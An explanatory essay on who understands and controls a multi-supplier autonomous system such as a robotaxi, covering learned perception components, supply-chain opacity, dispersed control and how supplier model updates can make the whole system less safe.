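# Who understands and controls an autonomous system whose learned components come from several suppliers

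## Who builds, updates and runs an autonomous system with learned components?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person deciding each action. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind, but many drones, some warehouse robots and a few medical devices also qualify. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes these machines from automated ones, which handle only the situations their designers foresaw. An autonomous system can also respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, which makes it valuable but also makes its behaviour hard to predict.

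Many autonomous systems depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. One company may train such a component, a second may build it into a vehicle and a third may run the vehicle. Any of these companies may change its part after an authority has approved the whole system.

### Programmed and learned components

Engineers write a programmed component as explicit rules. Another engineer can read a rule such as "brake if a collision is less than two seconds away" in the code, compare it with a written requirement, and test it with collision times above and below two seconds. To make a learned component, engineers instead collect examples, such as perhaps a million street images in which people have outlined every pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts the component's internal numbers, of which there may be many millions,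 until its output closely matches the outlines. The finished component consists of those numbers and contains no written explanation of how it tells a pedestrian from a life-sized poster of one.

Engineers train such a component because they cannot write a complete specification for it. Nobody can define in pixel values what every pedestrian looks like, including those in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden by a van. Training examples take the place of a full specification, but Dstl notes that they express the requirements only in part. They leave out some situations, training reproduces them only approximately, and the component may also learn unwanted patterns in the data.

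Engineers normally verify a product by checking it against its specification. For a conventional system, they break a broad aim down into precise low-level requirements, test those, and use the results to draw conclusions about how the whole system behaves. Dstl finds that where AI is involved, engineers can still produce individual pieces of evidence, but the links between them are much looser. With a learned component, engineers can check only against a sample of the specification, made up of test examples that were not used in training. A good score shows that the component handles cases similar to those in the sample, but nobody has written down which cases count as similar.

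Hardware, as well as data, can influence how a learned component behaves. The computer in a vehicle often stores numbers less precisely than the much larger machines used for training, as Dstl points out, so the same component can give different outputs on the two. Good data cost a lot to collect and label, which makes ready-made data sets attractive. A chip maker or a data vendor can therefore affect how a car drives without writing any driving software.

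Learned components can also exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people cannot read because their meaning comes from training and not from an engineer's definition. Conventional components exchange signals with an agreed meaning, such as a speed in metres per second. The robotaxi company Waymo uses both forms, according to its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025). Embeddings connect the parts of its driving model, which lets the company train those parts together. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which Waymo uses to check the car's behaviour while it drives.

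### The parties and their terms

A supplier delivers a component, model, data set or service to the company building the system. The integrator combines the components into a working system. The operator runs the finished system, and a public authority decides whether, and on what terms, it may be used. One company can hold several of these roles. Zoox, for example, designed its robotaxi from scratch and could build safety measures into the car, the software and the fleet operations, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

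An update is a change to software or a learned component after the system has gained approval or gone on sale. It may correct a single line of code or replace every number in a trained model.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system should work. A permit can also limit such conditions. A May 2026 California permit for one robotaxi lets the companies test it without a person at the wheel, day or night, at up to 45 miles an hour in two counties, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*.

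Assurance provides justified confidence that a system is safe enough. Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee and that the evidence often comes from several parties. Some evidence concerns how a company developed the product, including a supplier's track record, and some comes from tests of the product itself. A safety case arranges the evidence into a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can also cover changes after launch. Axios reports that Zoox's published framework includes how its engineers decide whether an update can be released safely.

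Certification is formal approval by an authority or a body it appoints. For vehicles the usual term is type approval, because the authority approves a design and the approval covers every car that matches it. It is harder to determine how far the approval extends once the design changes. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and judging evidence about the system while it is in use. Every developer needs it, because an autonomous system will eventually meet situations that its designers did not anticipate.

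### An invented robotaxi service

Suppose a robotaxi service has 1,000 cars and each drives 50,000 miles a year. Five parties share the work.

| Party | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Perception company | Supplier | Trains the perception model and delivers a new version every quarter |
| Carmaker | Supplier | Builds the vehicle, including its brakes |
| Driving-software company | Integrator | Writes the software that plans the car's path, and joins all the components into one system |
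| Fleet company | Operator | Runs and maintains the cars |
| Vehicle authority | Authority | Approves the vehicle |

The perception model is a learned component that turns readings from cameras and other sensors into a description of the car's surroundings. The fleet covers 50 million miles a year and gets a new perception model every quarter, so it drives about 12.5 million miles with each version.

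An ordinary stop involves three of the companies within a few seconds. A car is travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second, when someone steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. The perception model reports the pedestrian's position and speed. The integrator's software predicts where the person is going and requests a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. The carmaker's brake system turns that request into force at the wheels. At that rate the car needs 13.4² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 22.4 metres, to stop. Before braking, it covers the other 7.6 metres in just under 0.6 seconds, so braking must begin within that time.

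Those 0.6 seconds have to cover the time the model takes to recognise the pedestrian, the time the software takes to decide, and the time the brakes take to respond. If the perception company's model takes 0.3 seconds, the software and brakes have only 0.3 seconds left, unless the software commands harder braking. The fleet company also affects the outcome, because worn tyres lengthen the stop and a dirty lens can delay detection. The authority may have examined the car when it carried an earlier version of the model.

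### The Lucid, Nuro and Uber robotaxi

A real service with a similar division of work is close to opening in California. In July 2025 the carmaker Lucid, the driving-software company Nuro and the ride-hailing company Uber announced a joint robotaxi. Under the plan in Lucid (2025), Lucid builds the vehicle, an electric SUV called the Gravity, and fits the self-driving hardware on its own assembly line, and Nuro's software is added later, when Uber commissions the car. Uber licenses that software, the Nuro Driver, and will own and operate the cars together with outside fleet partners, according to Nuro's page about the programme. The first plan was for at least 20,000 cars over six years. According to the announcement that the law firm O'Melveny reproduces, Uber has since raised its commitment to at least 35,000 Lucid vehicles and its total investment in Lucid to $500 million, which makes Uber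 a part-owner of one of its suppliers.

Nuro comes closest to the role of integrator. It leads the development of the safety case, which rests on simulation, closed-course driving and supervised driving on public roads. Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025 (Lucid, 2025), and Nuro began testing them on Bay Area roads that December with a human supervisor in each. The software combines what Lucid (2026) calls "clear, verifiable safety logic" with a model trained end to end, meaning that training shapes the whole path from sensor readings to driving decisions. Nuro also describes a learned perception model as part of its technology. This arrangement is simpler than the invented one because the company that integrates the system also develops its perception.

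A fourth company, the chip maker NVIDIA, supplies part of what the learned model runs on. The software runs on an NVIDIA computer, and NVIDIA says the Nuro Driver is also built on its DriveOS safety architecture.

The connection between Nuro's software and Lucid's car is deliberately narrow. In an interview with Dickmann (2026), T. Schwarz of Nuro described it as steering, braking and acceleration plus a set of status and safety signals, and said that Nuro had fitted its system to two new vehicle platforms within a year. To brake, Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration rather than a brake pressure, and Lucid's system divides the braking between the electric motors and the hydraulic brakes. Lucid's sensors report back how much braking force is available. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) presents this to partners as "one less system to manage", which is a fair description of the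 benefit, but it also means that Nuro's safety argument depends on brake behaviour engineered by Lucid. Lucid says that its engineers work with partners to align safety assumptions and validation at every stage, but gives no details of those assumptions.

The companies answer to more than one authority. S&P Global's *Nuro secures CPUC permit to advance robo-taxi testing in California* reports that Nuro holds a pilot permit from the California Public Utilities Commission as well as the permit for driverless testing. On 24 November 2026 the companies announced that they had begun testing without a supervisor on board, initially in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. They plan to offer paid rides in the first quarter of 2027. The system has already changed between stages of testing. More than 100 cars are taking part in the current stage, and all of them carry newer hardware and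 software than the cars in the supervised phase, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*.

It is less clear who will change the system after launch. Nuro writes the driving software and published release notes for a version of it as early as 2023, so Nuro will presumably prepare its updates. Nuro says in *Scaling Safety* (2025) that every update passes through its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and reducing risks. But Lucid designs the braking and steering controls, and NVIDIA supplies the underlying platform. In their joint announcements of July 2025 and January 2026, the companies do not say who must approve an update before it reaches the cars, or whether Uber can refuse one.

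Companies other than the named operator may also help run the service day to day. In a guide for first responders in Texas, Nuro directs emergency calls about its vehicles to its own remote operations specialists. If the same arrangement applies to the Lucid cars, Uber and its fleet partners will own and operate them, but Nuro will answer the emergency calls.

Uber has made comparable arrangements elsewhere. In Madrid, the Chinese company WeRide is to supply the driving system and passengers are to book through Uber's app, while a third company, Avomo, invests in and manages the local fleet, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

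### A smaller case: an inspection drone

The same roles appear in machines that cost far less than a car. Imagine a survey firm that flies a drone along power lines to look for damage. The drone's manufacturer is the integrator. It builds the airframe and flight controls, and buys a learned model that recognises wires so that the drone can avoid them. The survey firm is the operator, and an aviation authority sets the terms on which it may fly. Now suppose the firm fits a heavier camera and connects it to a different wire-detection model. The drone now takes longer to stop, and its avoidance system depends on a model that the manufacturer has never tested with it. These changes make the survey firm an integrator too, though it may not employ anyone who has done that job before.

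## Why does no single party understand or control the whole system?

The survey firm could ask the maker of its wire-detection model how the model will perform on a drone that takes longer to stop, but the maker might not know or might refuse to say. Robotaxi companies face both problems. More disclosure helps only when somebody knows the answer. Even if a supplier gave the integrator all its files, the supplier's own engineers could not fully explain the component.

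### What the maker does not know

The makers of a perception model, like those of any learned component, have no readable rules to inspect and no complete specification to check the model against. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on the safety and regulation of automated driving, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between a system's intended and specified functions. The gap arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions cover more than the explicit specification does.

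A requirement such as "give way to pedestrians at crossings" leaves out much of what its writers want. They also want the car to drive on when someone is merely standing at the kerb talking on the phone, and to obey a police officer who waves it through. Adding these cases to the requirement would only bring others to light. Burton and McDermid attribute this gap between what is wanted and what is specified to three causes: the unpredictability of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and its interactions with other machines and people, and the transfer of decisions from a person to a system that lacks that person's understanding of the context. Carmakers could live with the gap for so long because the driver handled such cases, so a specification for brakes did not have to mention police officers.

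The same paper distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that result. Specification uncertainty is doubt about what counts as safe behaviour, technical uncertainty is doubt about how the components will perform, and assurance uncertainty is doubt about the safety argument and its evidence. In practice they compound. For example, if the perception company has not settled whether people on mobility scooters count as pedestrians, it does not know whether its test pictures include enough of them. When the model then misses one on the road, nobody can identify the requirement it broke.

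Some tasks leave a much smaller gap than others. Burton and McDermid contrast a function that reads traffic signs and warns about the speed limit with one that recognises pedestrians in a city. Authorities publish the designs of their signs, so an engineer can list nearly everything the sign reader must handle. Burton and McDermid limit their analysis to machine learning for specific, well-defined tasks, and exclude systems trained end to end because these raise too many open questions. Nuro's software includes a model trained end to end, so the Lucid robotaxi is partly outside their analysis and harder than the case they analysed.

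### What the maker does not tell

Suppose the integrator in the invented robotaxi service receives a model it can run, a description of the outputs and a summary of test results. The perception company keeps the training images, the versions that failed and its list of situations in which the model does badly. Both the integrator and a competitor would find that list more useful than anything else in the company's files, so the company has a reason not to share it.

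Self-driving car developers interviewed for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) said they withheld safety-critical data chiefly because it reveals how a company designs its cars. For example, the way a company classifies near misses shows what it considers dangerous, which the industry has not agreed on. Some interviewees also feared that outsiders could infer the structure of their models or how their data-preparation tools worked. A supplier may well be more open with a paying customer under a confidentiality agreement than with the rest of the industry, but a customer that learned enough could start building its own perception model.

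Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe the result as visibility and control gaps. Each party typically sees and can change only the components it manages, so usually nobody can observe all the components and their interactions. Testing the finished product shows the outcome but not how it came about, and testing a single component misses its interactions with the others. Neumann and Singh base their argument on how language model products are built and don't measure how often the gaps cause harm. The argument also applies to vehicles, except that a car's main components are installed before a trip, so its engineers at least know which ones were involved, whereas a chatbot service may choose some of its components while it runs.

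Neumann and Singh doubt that suppliers could fill these gaps by publishing the numbers inside their models, because other parts of the system can remain closed. An integrator with full access to the perception model would learn nothing from it about the carmaker's brake software or the fleet company's cleaning records.

Outsiders struggle even to establish who supplies whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, gathered more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. They warn that public documents omit private deals. They started their search from 36 developers of large general-purpose models, so the map is densest around those companies and probably has little on the makers of vehicle components.

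### The supply chain as a graph

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) puts these difficulties into mathematical form. It represents the supply chain as a directed graph in which each component is a point and an arrow runs from A to B if B's makers used A to produce it. A is then a parent of B, and B's ancestors are its parents, grandparents and so on. For each component v, a function h_v represents what its makers do to turn the parents into v, such as training with particular settings. The paper's graph includes only models and data sets, but an engineer could add other parts, such as a robotaxi's brakes, with an arrow that stands for a signal.

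Suppose the perception company in the invented service buys street images from a data vendor. One arrow runs from the images to the perception model, and another runs from the model to the integrator's driving software.

In the graph, a component is non-modular if two different sets of functions, for the component and its ancestors, would produce exactly the same behaviour. Anyone who has only the finished component then cannot work out what each ancestor contributed. Hopkins and colleagues compare such a component to a blended soup rather than a Lego model. For example, if a robotaxi brakes late for a pedestrian at dusk, a bystander cannot tell whether the perception model reported her late, or reported her in time but with low confidence, so that the integrator's software waited for another reading.

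Taken literally, this definition also covers a lot of ordinary machinery, since a half-second delay could always be 0.3 seconds in one part and 0.2 in the other, or the reverse. In practice, what matters is whether anyone can inspect what passes between the parts. If the perception model passes on a position and a speed with a time stamp, the car's log will show which part was slow. The comparison to soup is fair if the two companies trained their parts together and the parts exchange embeddings, because the log then contains lists of numbers with no agreed meaning.

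A hidden interaction is a dependence between upstream components that the party using them cannot see. Formally, a party knows its ancestors and the arrows among them only up to m steps back, and hidden interactions lie further away. Suppose the integrator knows only its direct suppliers (m = 1). It buys a set of labelled street scenes from another firm and uses them to decide how confident the perception model must be before the car brakes. The integrator does not know that this firm made the set from the same vendor's images that the perception company used to train its model.

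Models often give higher confidence scores to images they have trained on. Suppose this model gives 0.95 to pedestrians in the familiar scenes and 0.80 to equally visible pedestrians on new streets. A threshold of 0.90 then looks harmless in office tests but delays braking on those streets. Each supplier delivered what it had promised, and the integrator has no reason to look for the problem. Hopkins and colleagues argue more generally that a party unaware of an interaction will not monitor for it and may have no way to repair it.

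Control is dispersed when one party can change its part of the system in a way that another party cannot undo by changing its own. Formally, control is dispersed at component v if others can alter v's ancestors within m steps so that no function h_v available to v's makers restores the original behaviour. If a new perception model reports every position half a metre too far to the left, the integrator can subtract the half metre, so it has kept control. But if the new model puts people pushing bicycles into the same category as cyclists, and the driving software used to treat the two differently, rewriting that software cannot restore the distinction because the information no longer reaches it.

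What is available depends on the integrator. One with its own perception engineers could recover the distinction from the camera images, although it would then be building the component it had meant to buy. A large company can therefore control a system that a small one could not control with the same components.

Arrows can also form a loop. If the fleet company sends its recordings back to the perception company, which trains the next model on them, how the cars drive today affects what that model learns about how pedestrians behave around cars. Hopkins and colleagues warn that such feedback does more damage when it combines with hidden interactions or dispersed control. Their definitions make all these situations precise but don't show how often they arise in real products.

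### What happens to an explanation on its way down the chain

Hopkins and colleagues measured one consequence of limited access. They imagine a rule that requires a company to explain each decision its product makes, and their example is a hiring tool that uses other firms' models to process applications. A popular explanation method called LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the output changes, and fits a straight-line approximation. The resulting weights show how much each input matters near that case. LIME can take hundreds or thousands of queries to a model. The company at the end of the chain cannot query its suppliers' models that often, so it asks each supplier for an explanation and combines these with its own.

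The chain rule of calculus combines the supplier's and the hiring company's weights by multiplying them. If the supplier finds that one unit of experience raises its score by 2, and the hiring company finds that one unit of score raises the final rating by 3, then one unit of experience raises the rating by 6. Multiplying the weights also compounds their errors. If both weights are 10 per cent too high, the product is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21 per cent too high.

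For a straight chain of d models, Hopkins and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected squared error of the combined explanation:

error at the end ≤ K^(d−1) × (error at the start) + c × (1 + K + … + K^(d−2))

The constant K is the sum of a measure of how strongly each model passes on changes in its input and a measure of how noisy each company's explanation is. The constant c also depends on the noise. With K at 1.5 and five models, the initial error can grow about fivefold, and the second term adds a little over eight times c. The paper shows that some chains reach the limit, and it describes the growth as exponential in the length of the chain. That holds when K is greater than 1. With K at 0.5, the initial error would shrink to about a sixteenth, and the total would stay bounded however long the chain became. Exponential growth is therefore a risk in chains whose models amplify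 small changes or whose suppliers explain them carelessly, but not in every long chain.

In the experiment, the chains also branched. The final model drew on several parents, each of which drew on the same number of parents of its own, and the experiment varied both this number and the depth of the chain. Every model was a small neural network trained on artificial data with 12 features. For each of 100 inputs, each of the 50 trials compared the explanation assembled from the suppliers' pieces with the explanation available to someone with access to the whole chain.

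The assembled and direct explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as each model gained more parents. The squared difference between them rose for the median input and for the inputs that fared worst, but fell slightly, on a very small scale, for those that fared best. A rejected applicant would also consistently have to move farther to change the decision when following the assembled explanation than when following the direct one.

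The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The experiments used 50 or 100 queries per explanation, fewer than the hundreds or thousands the paper describes as typical, so a supplier that uses more queries should pass on smaller errors. The networks and data were also simple, because the aim was to study explanations, not performance. A robotaxi's chain is short by comparison but can be wide, because perception may draw on cameras, radar and laser sensors whose makers each process the signals first. The finding about width therefore matters more when an integrator tries to find out which input delayed a stop.

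In a second experiment, on upstream design choices, Hopkins and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds. They imposed a fairness rule on a base model, then adapted the model under the downstream developer's own rule. A stronger upstream rule left the downstream developer with a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and the upstream rule affected that trade-off more than the downstream rule did. They adapted only the last layer of each network, which left the downstream developer little room to change the model. An integrator that adapts a purchased perception model as lightly would be working within limits that its supplier had set for other reasons.

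### Four powers over each component

Control is easier to assess as four powers: changing a component, approving a change, observing the component's behavior, and stopping it. The table shows who holds each power in the invented service under one plausible set of contracts.

| Component | Change | Approve a change | Observe | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception model | Perception company | Integrator, before installing a version | Perception company (internals); integrator (outputs) | Integrator, by refusing a version or grounding the cars |
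| Driving software | Integrator | Integrator; authority, if the change affects its approval | Integrator | Integrator, remotely |
| Brakes | Carmaker | Carmaker; authority, for some design changes | Carmaker (internals); integrator (reported braking force) | Carmaker, through a recall |
| Tyres and sensor lenses | Fleet company | Fleet company, within the carmaker's instructions | Fleet company, at inspections | Fleet company, by parking the car |
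| Whole car in service | Fleet company, through routes and hours | Authority | Fleet company (trips); authority (reports) | Fleet company or authority |

The perception company can change the component that every stop depends on, but it cannot take a car off the road. The fleet company can park all 1,000 cars, though it knows less than any of its suppliers about when it should. The integrator cannot inspect the internals of the model it approves, so its approval is only as good as the tests it runs on the outputs.

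The power to stop is also cruder than it appears in the table. A car cannot drive without its perception model, so anyone who suspects a fault in the current model must either go back to an older version, if the rest of the software still works with it, or halt the service. Halting 1,000 cars on a suspicion costs the fleet company its income, and the party with the best grounds for suspicion may be a supplier that loses nothing by waiting.

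### Several controllers with different models

A party with the right powers can still use them badly if it misunderstands the car. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2004) built a theory of accidents around this possibility in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Earlier methods explained an accident as a chain of failures, but Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and adopts four conditions for control from systems theory. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, needs a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out the system's state. The model may have only one or two variables, as in a thermostat, or be very large, as in air traffic control.

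On this account, accidents often happen when a controller's model no longer matches the process it controls. With several controllers, the models must also match one another. Suppose the fleet company fits cheaper tyres that allow a deceleration of only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, but the integrator's software still uses the old tyres' figure of 7. A car is travelling at 13.4 metres a second towards a pedestrian. The software calculates that the car needs 12.8 metres to stop, so it waits for a clearer reading and brakes 16 metres from the pedestrian. The car actually needs 18 metres, and it hits the pedestrian at about 10 miles an hour. The tyres, software and brakes have all worked as their makers intended. The remedy in this case is feedback. The Lucid robotaxi has some, since Lucid's sensors report the available braking force to Nuro's software.

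Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, argue more broadly that a complex system can fail without a faulty part, and they apply this to governments as well as machines. Britain was then preparing to allow automated lane-keeping systems on its motorways. On some motorways, a red X above a lane means drivers must leave it. The proposed lane-keeping rules did not mention these signs or require cars to be able to change lanes. Each set of rules made sense by itself, but a car could meet the lane-keeping rules and still be unable to obey a red X.

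Leveson uses Leplat's studies of the steel industry to show that such mismatches concentrate at the boundary between two controllers. In one plant, a signal that told transport workers about the state of the blast furnace stopped working, and nobody repaired it because each department was waiting for the other to do it. A dirty camera lens could go uncleaned for the same reason if the perception company expected the fleet company to notice it during cleaning and the fleet company expected the software to raise an alarm. Mismatches also concentrate where two controllers act on the same thing. Leplat found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where activities overlapped, although such areas made up a small share of the total.

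Accidents can also happen when all the controllers agree. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) discusses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with ethylbenzene, a liquid that operators used to warm up the reactor. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests. Designers and operators all believed that a runaway reaction was impossible, and the protection devices worked as designed until the pressure overwhelmed them. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell sites. Evidently, knowledge can fail to spread even within one company, so separate ownership is only part of the problem.

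The theory is hard to apply to a system with many suppliers. To find mismatched models before an accident, an analyst must map every controller, what it can do and what it assumes, which requires knowledge that the companies keep from one another. Burton and McDermid also find that existing safety analysis methods, including the one based on Leveson's theory, do not yet capture how uncertainty spreads between the technical, management and regulatory levels. They think Leveson's method could be extended to do so.

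### Nobody ever understood an airliner either

No single person has ever understood every part of an airliner, yet people fly safely every day, so an aircraft engineer could reasonably object that this problem is not new. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) give the objection some support in *Safer Complex Systems*, a study for the engineering safety programme Engineering X. They found that good long-term management had brought sustained falls in accident and death rates in some fields. But they also warn that complexity is now outstripping engineering methods, partly because of artificial intelligence.

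Past accidents also support the objection, because divided knowledge caused disasters long before systems relied on learned components. In 1995, the pilot of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo, which the paper chart identified as R. In the flight computer, R meant a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. One company had supplied both the charts and the navigation data but, according to Leveson, had not told airlines that they differed. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight partly because it carried navigation software from Ariane 4, which followed a different path. Before a Milstar satellite was lost, nobody had tested the launch vehicle's software with the actual flight data tape, because everyone assumed that somebody else was doing it.

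Partial knowledge was usually sufficient because engineers had interface specifications, which are written statements of what one component will do for another and under what conditions. The carmaker might promise that on a dry road, for any request up to 6 metres per second squared, the car will come within 5 per cent of the requested deceleration in 0.2 seconds or less. The carmaker can check this on a test track, and the integrator can rely on it without knowing anything about hydraulics, as long as its requests stay within the limit. If every component has such a specification, and each one guarantees the conditions that the next depends on, the engineers can reason about the whole system even though none of them understands all of it. The Cali accident is consistent with this, since the fault lay in a mismatch that somebody could find, describe in one line and correct.

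A comparable promise for the perception model might be that it "reports 99 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres in daylight", but this is much less useful. "Pedestrian" has no complete definition, which is the semantic gap again. The 99 per cent is an average over some collection of test scenes, and a street outside a school may be nothing like them. The promise also leaves out how the errors cluster, so a model can meet it whether its misses are independent or persistent. Suppose the model examines ten pictures a second and misses 1 per cent of the pedestrians in each. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row, for half a second, would be one in ten billion. If a miss comes from something that persists, such as an umbrella, the chance could be close to one in a hundred.

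An integrator could try to fill in a missing specification by experiment. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (Fujinami, Waga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for third-party components. The integrator sends inputs to each closed component, records the outputs, and uses them to build a Moore machine, which is a model made up of states, an output for each state, and rules for moving between states. The method saves effort by leaving out behaviour that can never affect the complete system. It suits a door controller with a few commands, but not a component that processes camera images, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can have 2^10,000 forms.

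The objection is also supported by the fact that airlines and licensing authorities have relied on pilots and drivers for a century without an interface specification for them. But an examiner who watches someone drive for forty minutes can assume a great deal, including that the candidate knows what a child is and would recognise one in a Halloween costume. Nobody can assume that of a perception model, however well it scores. Burton and McDermid's point about the transfer of decisions applies here, because the person at the controls used to make up for what the specification left out.

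Learned components therefore make interfaces less helpful, and how much less depends on where the boundary between companies falls. The companies can still specify units, formats and timing. If a component outputs a position or a speed, they can also specify what the output means, but they can promise its accuracy only statistically. If it outputs embeddings, they can't specify the meaning. Nuro develops its own perception and connects to Lucid's car at the steering, brakes and accelerator, where both companies can make written promises that can be checked on a test track. The invented service buys its perception from another company, so its boundary falls where a written promise can guarantee the least.

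## How does a supplier's update change the behaviour of the whole system?

Every quarter, the perception company in the invented robotaxi service sends the integrator a new model and a summary of its test results. Suppose the latest summary shows that the new model misses 3.0 per cent of pedestrians, compared with 4.0 per cent for the model now in the cars. The integrator has good reason to want the new model, but whether the cars will drive more safely depends on which pedestrians it misses and how the other companies have designed their components around the old model's mistakes.

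### Fewer misses, but different ones

Suppose the test set has 10,000 cases, each with one pedestrian in view. The new model detects 250 pedestrians that the old one missed, but misses 150 that the old one detected.

| | New model detects | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model detected | 9,450 | 150 | 9,600 |
| Old model missed | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

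A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Here the old version misses 4.0 per cent of all cases. The new version corrects 2.5 percentage points of those misses but adds 1.5 points of negative flips, so it misses 3.0 per cent, and half of its misses are negative flips.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposed that developers report two scores with every update. The first is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right, which here is 9,450 out of 9,600, or 98.4 per cent. The second is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made, which here is only 50 per cent.

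The low score matters because the other companies have had time to adapt to the old model's weaknesses. Suppose the integrator has taken precautions against 60 per cent of the old model's 400 misses, for example by slowing the cars near bus shelters, where the model often missed people. That left 160 misses unprotected. After the update, the same precautions cover 60 per cent of the 150 misses that the two models share, which leaves 60, but none of the 150 new ones, so 210 are now unprotected. The model misses a quarter fewer pedestrians, yet the system has about 30 per cent more unprotected misses. With these figures, the update increases unprotected misses whenever the precautions cover more than 40 per cent of the old ones. The increase is larger for an integrator that studied the old model closely and so covered more of its misses.

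An update can cause flips, where the new version gets wrong what the old one got right, even if it is just as accurate overall. Training usually starts from random numbers, and two runs can end with the same accuracy but different errors. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their starting numbers. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce flips on about 5.2 per cent. Replacing a much weaker network, AlexNet, with one of these still produced flips on about 3 per cent, despite the large gain in accuracy.

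### How the change reaches other components

A learned system mixes its input signals, so nobody can improve one in isolation. If one input changes, the best weight for every other input may change too. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The phrase exaggerates a little, but in the robotaxi it is easy to trace how one change leads to others.

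A supplier's update can make the whole system less safe if the integrator's software still corrects for an error that the update removed. Suppose the old model reported every pedestrian 5 per cent too close, so that someone 30 metres away appeared at 28.5 metres, and the integrator compensated by dividing each distance by 0.95. The new model correctly reports 30 metres, but the software still divides by 0.95, so the car treats the pedestrian as 31.6 metres away and brakes too late. Sculley and colleagues warn that such corrections can accumulate until improving any single component makes the system worse.

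An update can also make the integrator's braking threshold of 0.90 unsuitable, even if the integrator chose it using images the model had never seen. For example, the old model might have been overconfident, with detections scored at 0.90 right only 80 per cent of the time. Once the perception company corrects the scores, the same pedestrians get 0.80, which is below the threshold. If the car needs three more pictures to reach a high enough score, at ten pictures a second, it travels another 4 metres at 30 miles an hour. In the ordinary stop described earlier, a car that had already used 0.5 seconds of its margin would then have to brake at about 4.7 metres per second squared instead of 4. It would still stop in time, but a driver close behind would have less time to react.

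An update can also change timing and format. If a larger network takes 0.4 seconds instead of 0.3, the car travels another 1.3 metres before it can respond. A new version might add a category for people on scooters, and driving software with no rule for that label might treat them as unknown stationary objects. Ordinary software checks readily catch a missing field or an unknown label, but not a field that looks the same and now means something different, such as the corrected confidence score.

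An update can also make components fail in the same situations when they previously failed in different ones. If the camera model misses 4 per cent of pedestrians, all at dusk, and the laser model misses 4 per cent, all in heavy rain, one of them always detects the pedestrian. Suppose a new camera model misses only 3 per cent, but a third of those misses occur in rain scenes where the laser model also misses the pedestrian. As a result, 1 per cent of pedestrians now go undetected by both models, up from none.

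The integrator can repair several of these faults in its own software by deleting the correction or resetting the threshold. But the perception company doesn't know that the correction exists, and the integrator may not know that the scores have changed. Sculley and colleagues also describe the problem of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its maker's knowledge. For instance, the fleet company might use drops in the confidence scores to decide which lenses to clean, and nobody would think to warn it about an update.

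### Experiments with better components

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) paid people to imitate a better component, to find out what it would do without building it. The system they studied writes captions for pictures in three steps. A detector lists words for what the picture contains, a language model writes candidate captions from those words without access to the picture, and a ranker picks the best one. For 1,000 images, workers corrected the output of one component at a time, the rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and workers judged the resulting captions.

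Before any corrections, 57.8 per cent of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's list of objects raised this to 69.1 per cent, but correcting its list of activities lowered it to 57.1 per cent. That drop is only seven images in 1,000 and could be chance, but the correct information still brought no gain. The language model often could not turn the corrected words into a sensible sentence, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting all three components raised the figure to 86.9 per cent.

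An integrator that retrains its own components after each supplier update can still end up with a worse system. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and passes them to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower error on its own test (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors. They then measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false alarms. The car score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one detector design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another. The pedestrian score fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first design. With the second, it barely changed, but it did fall when measured on a map-like view from above.

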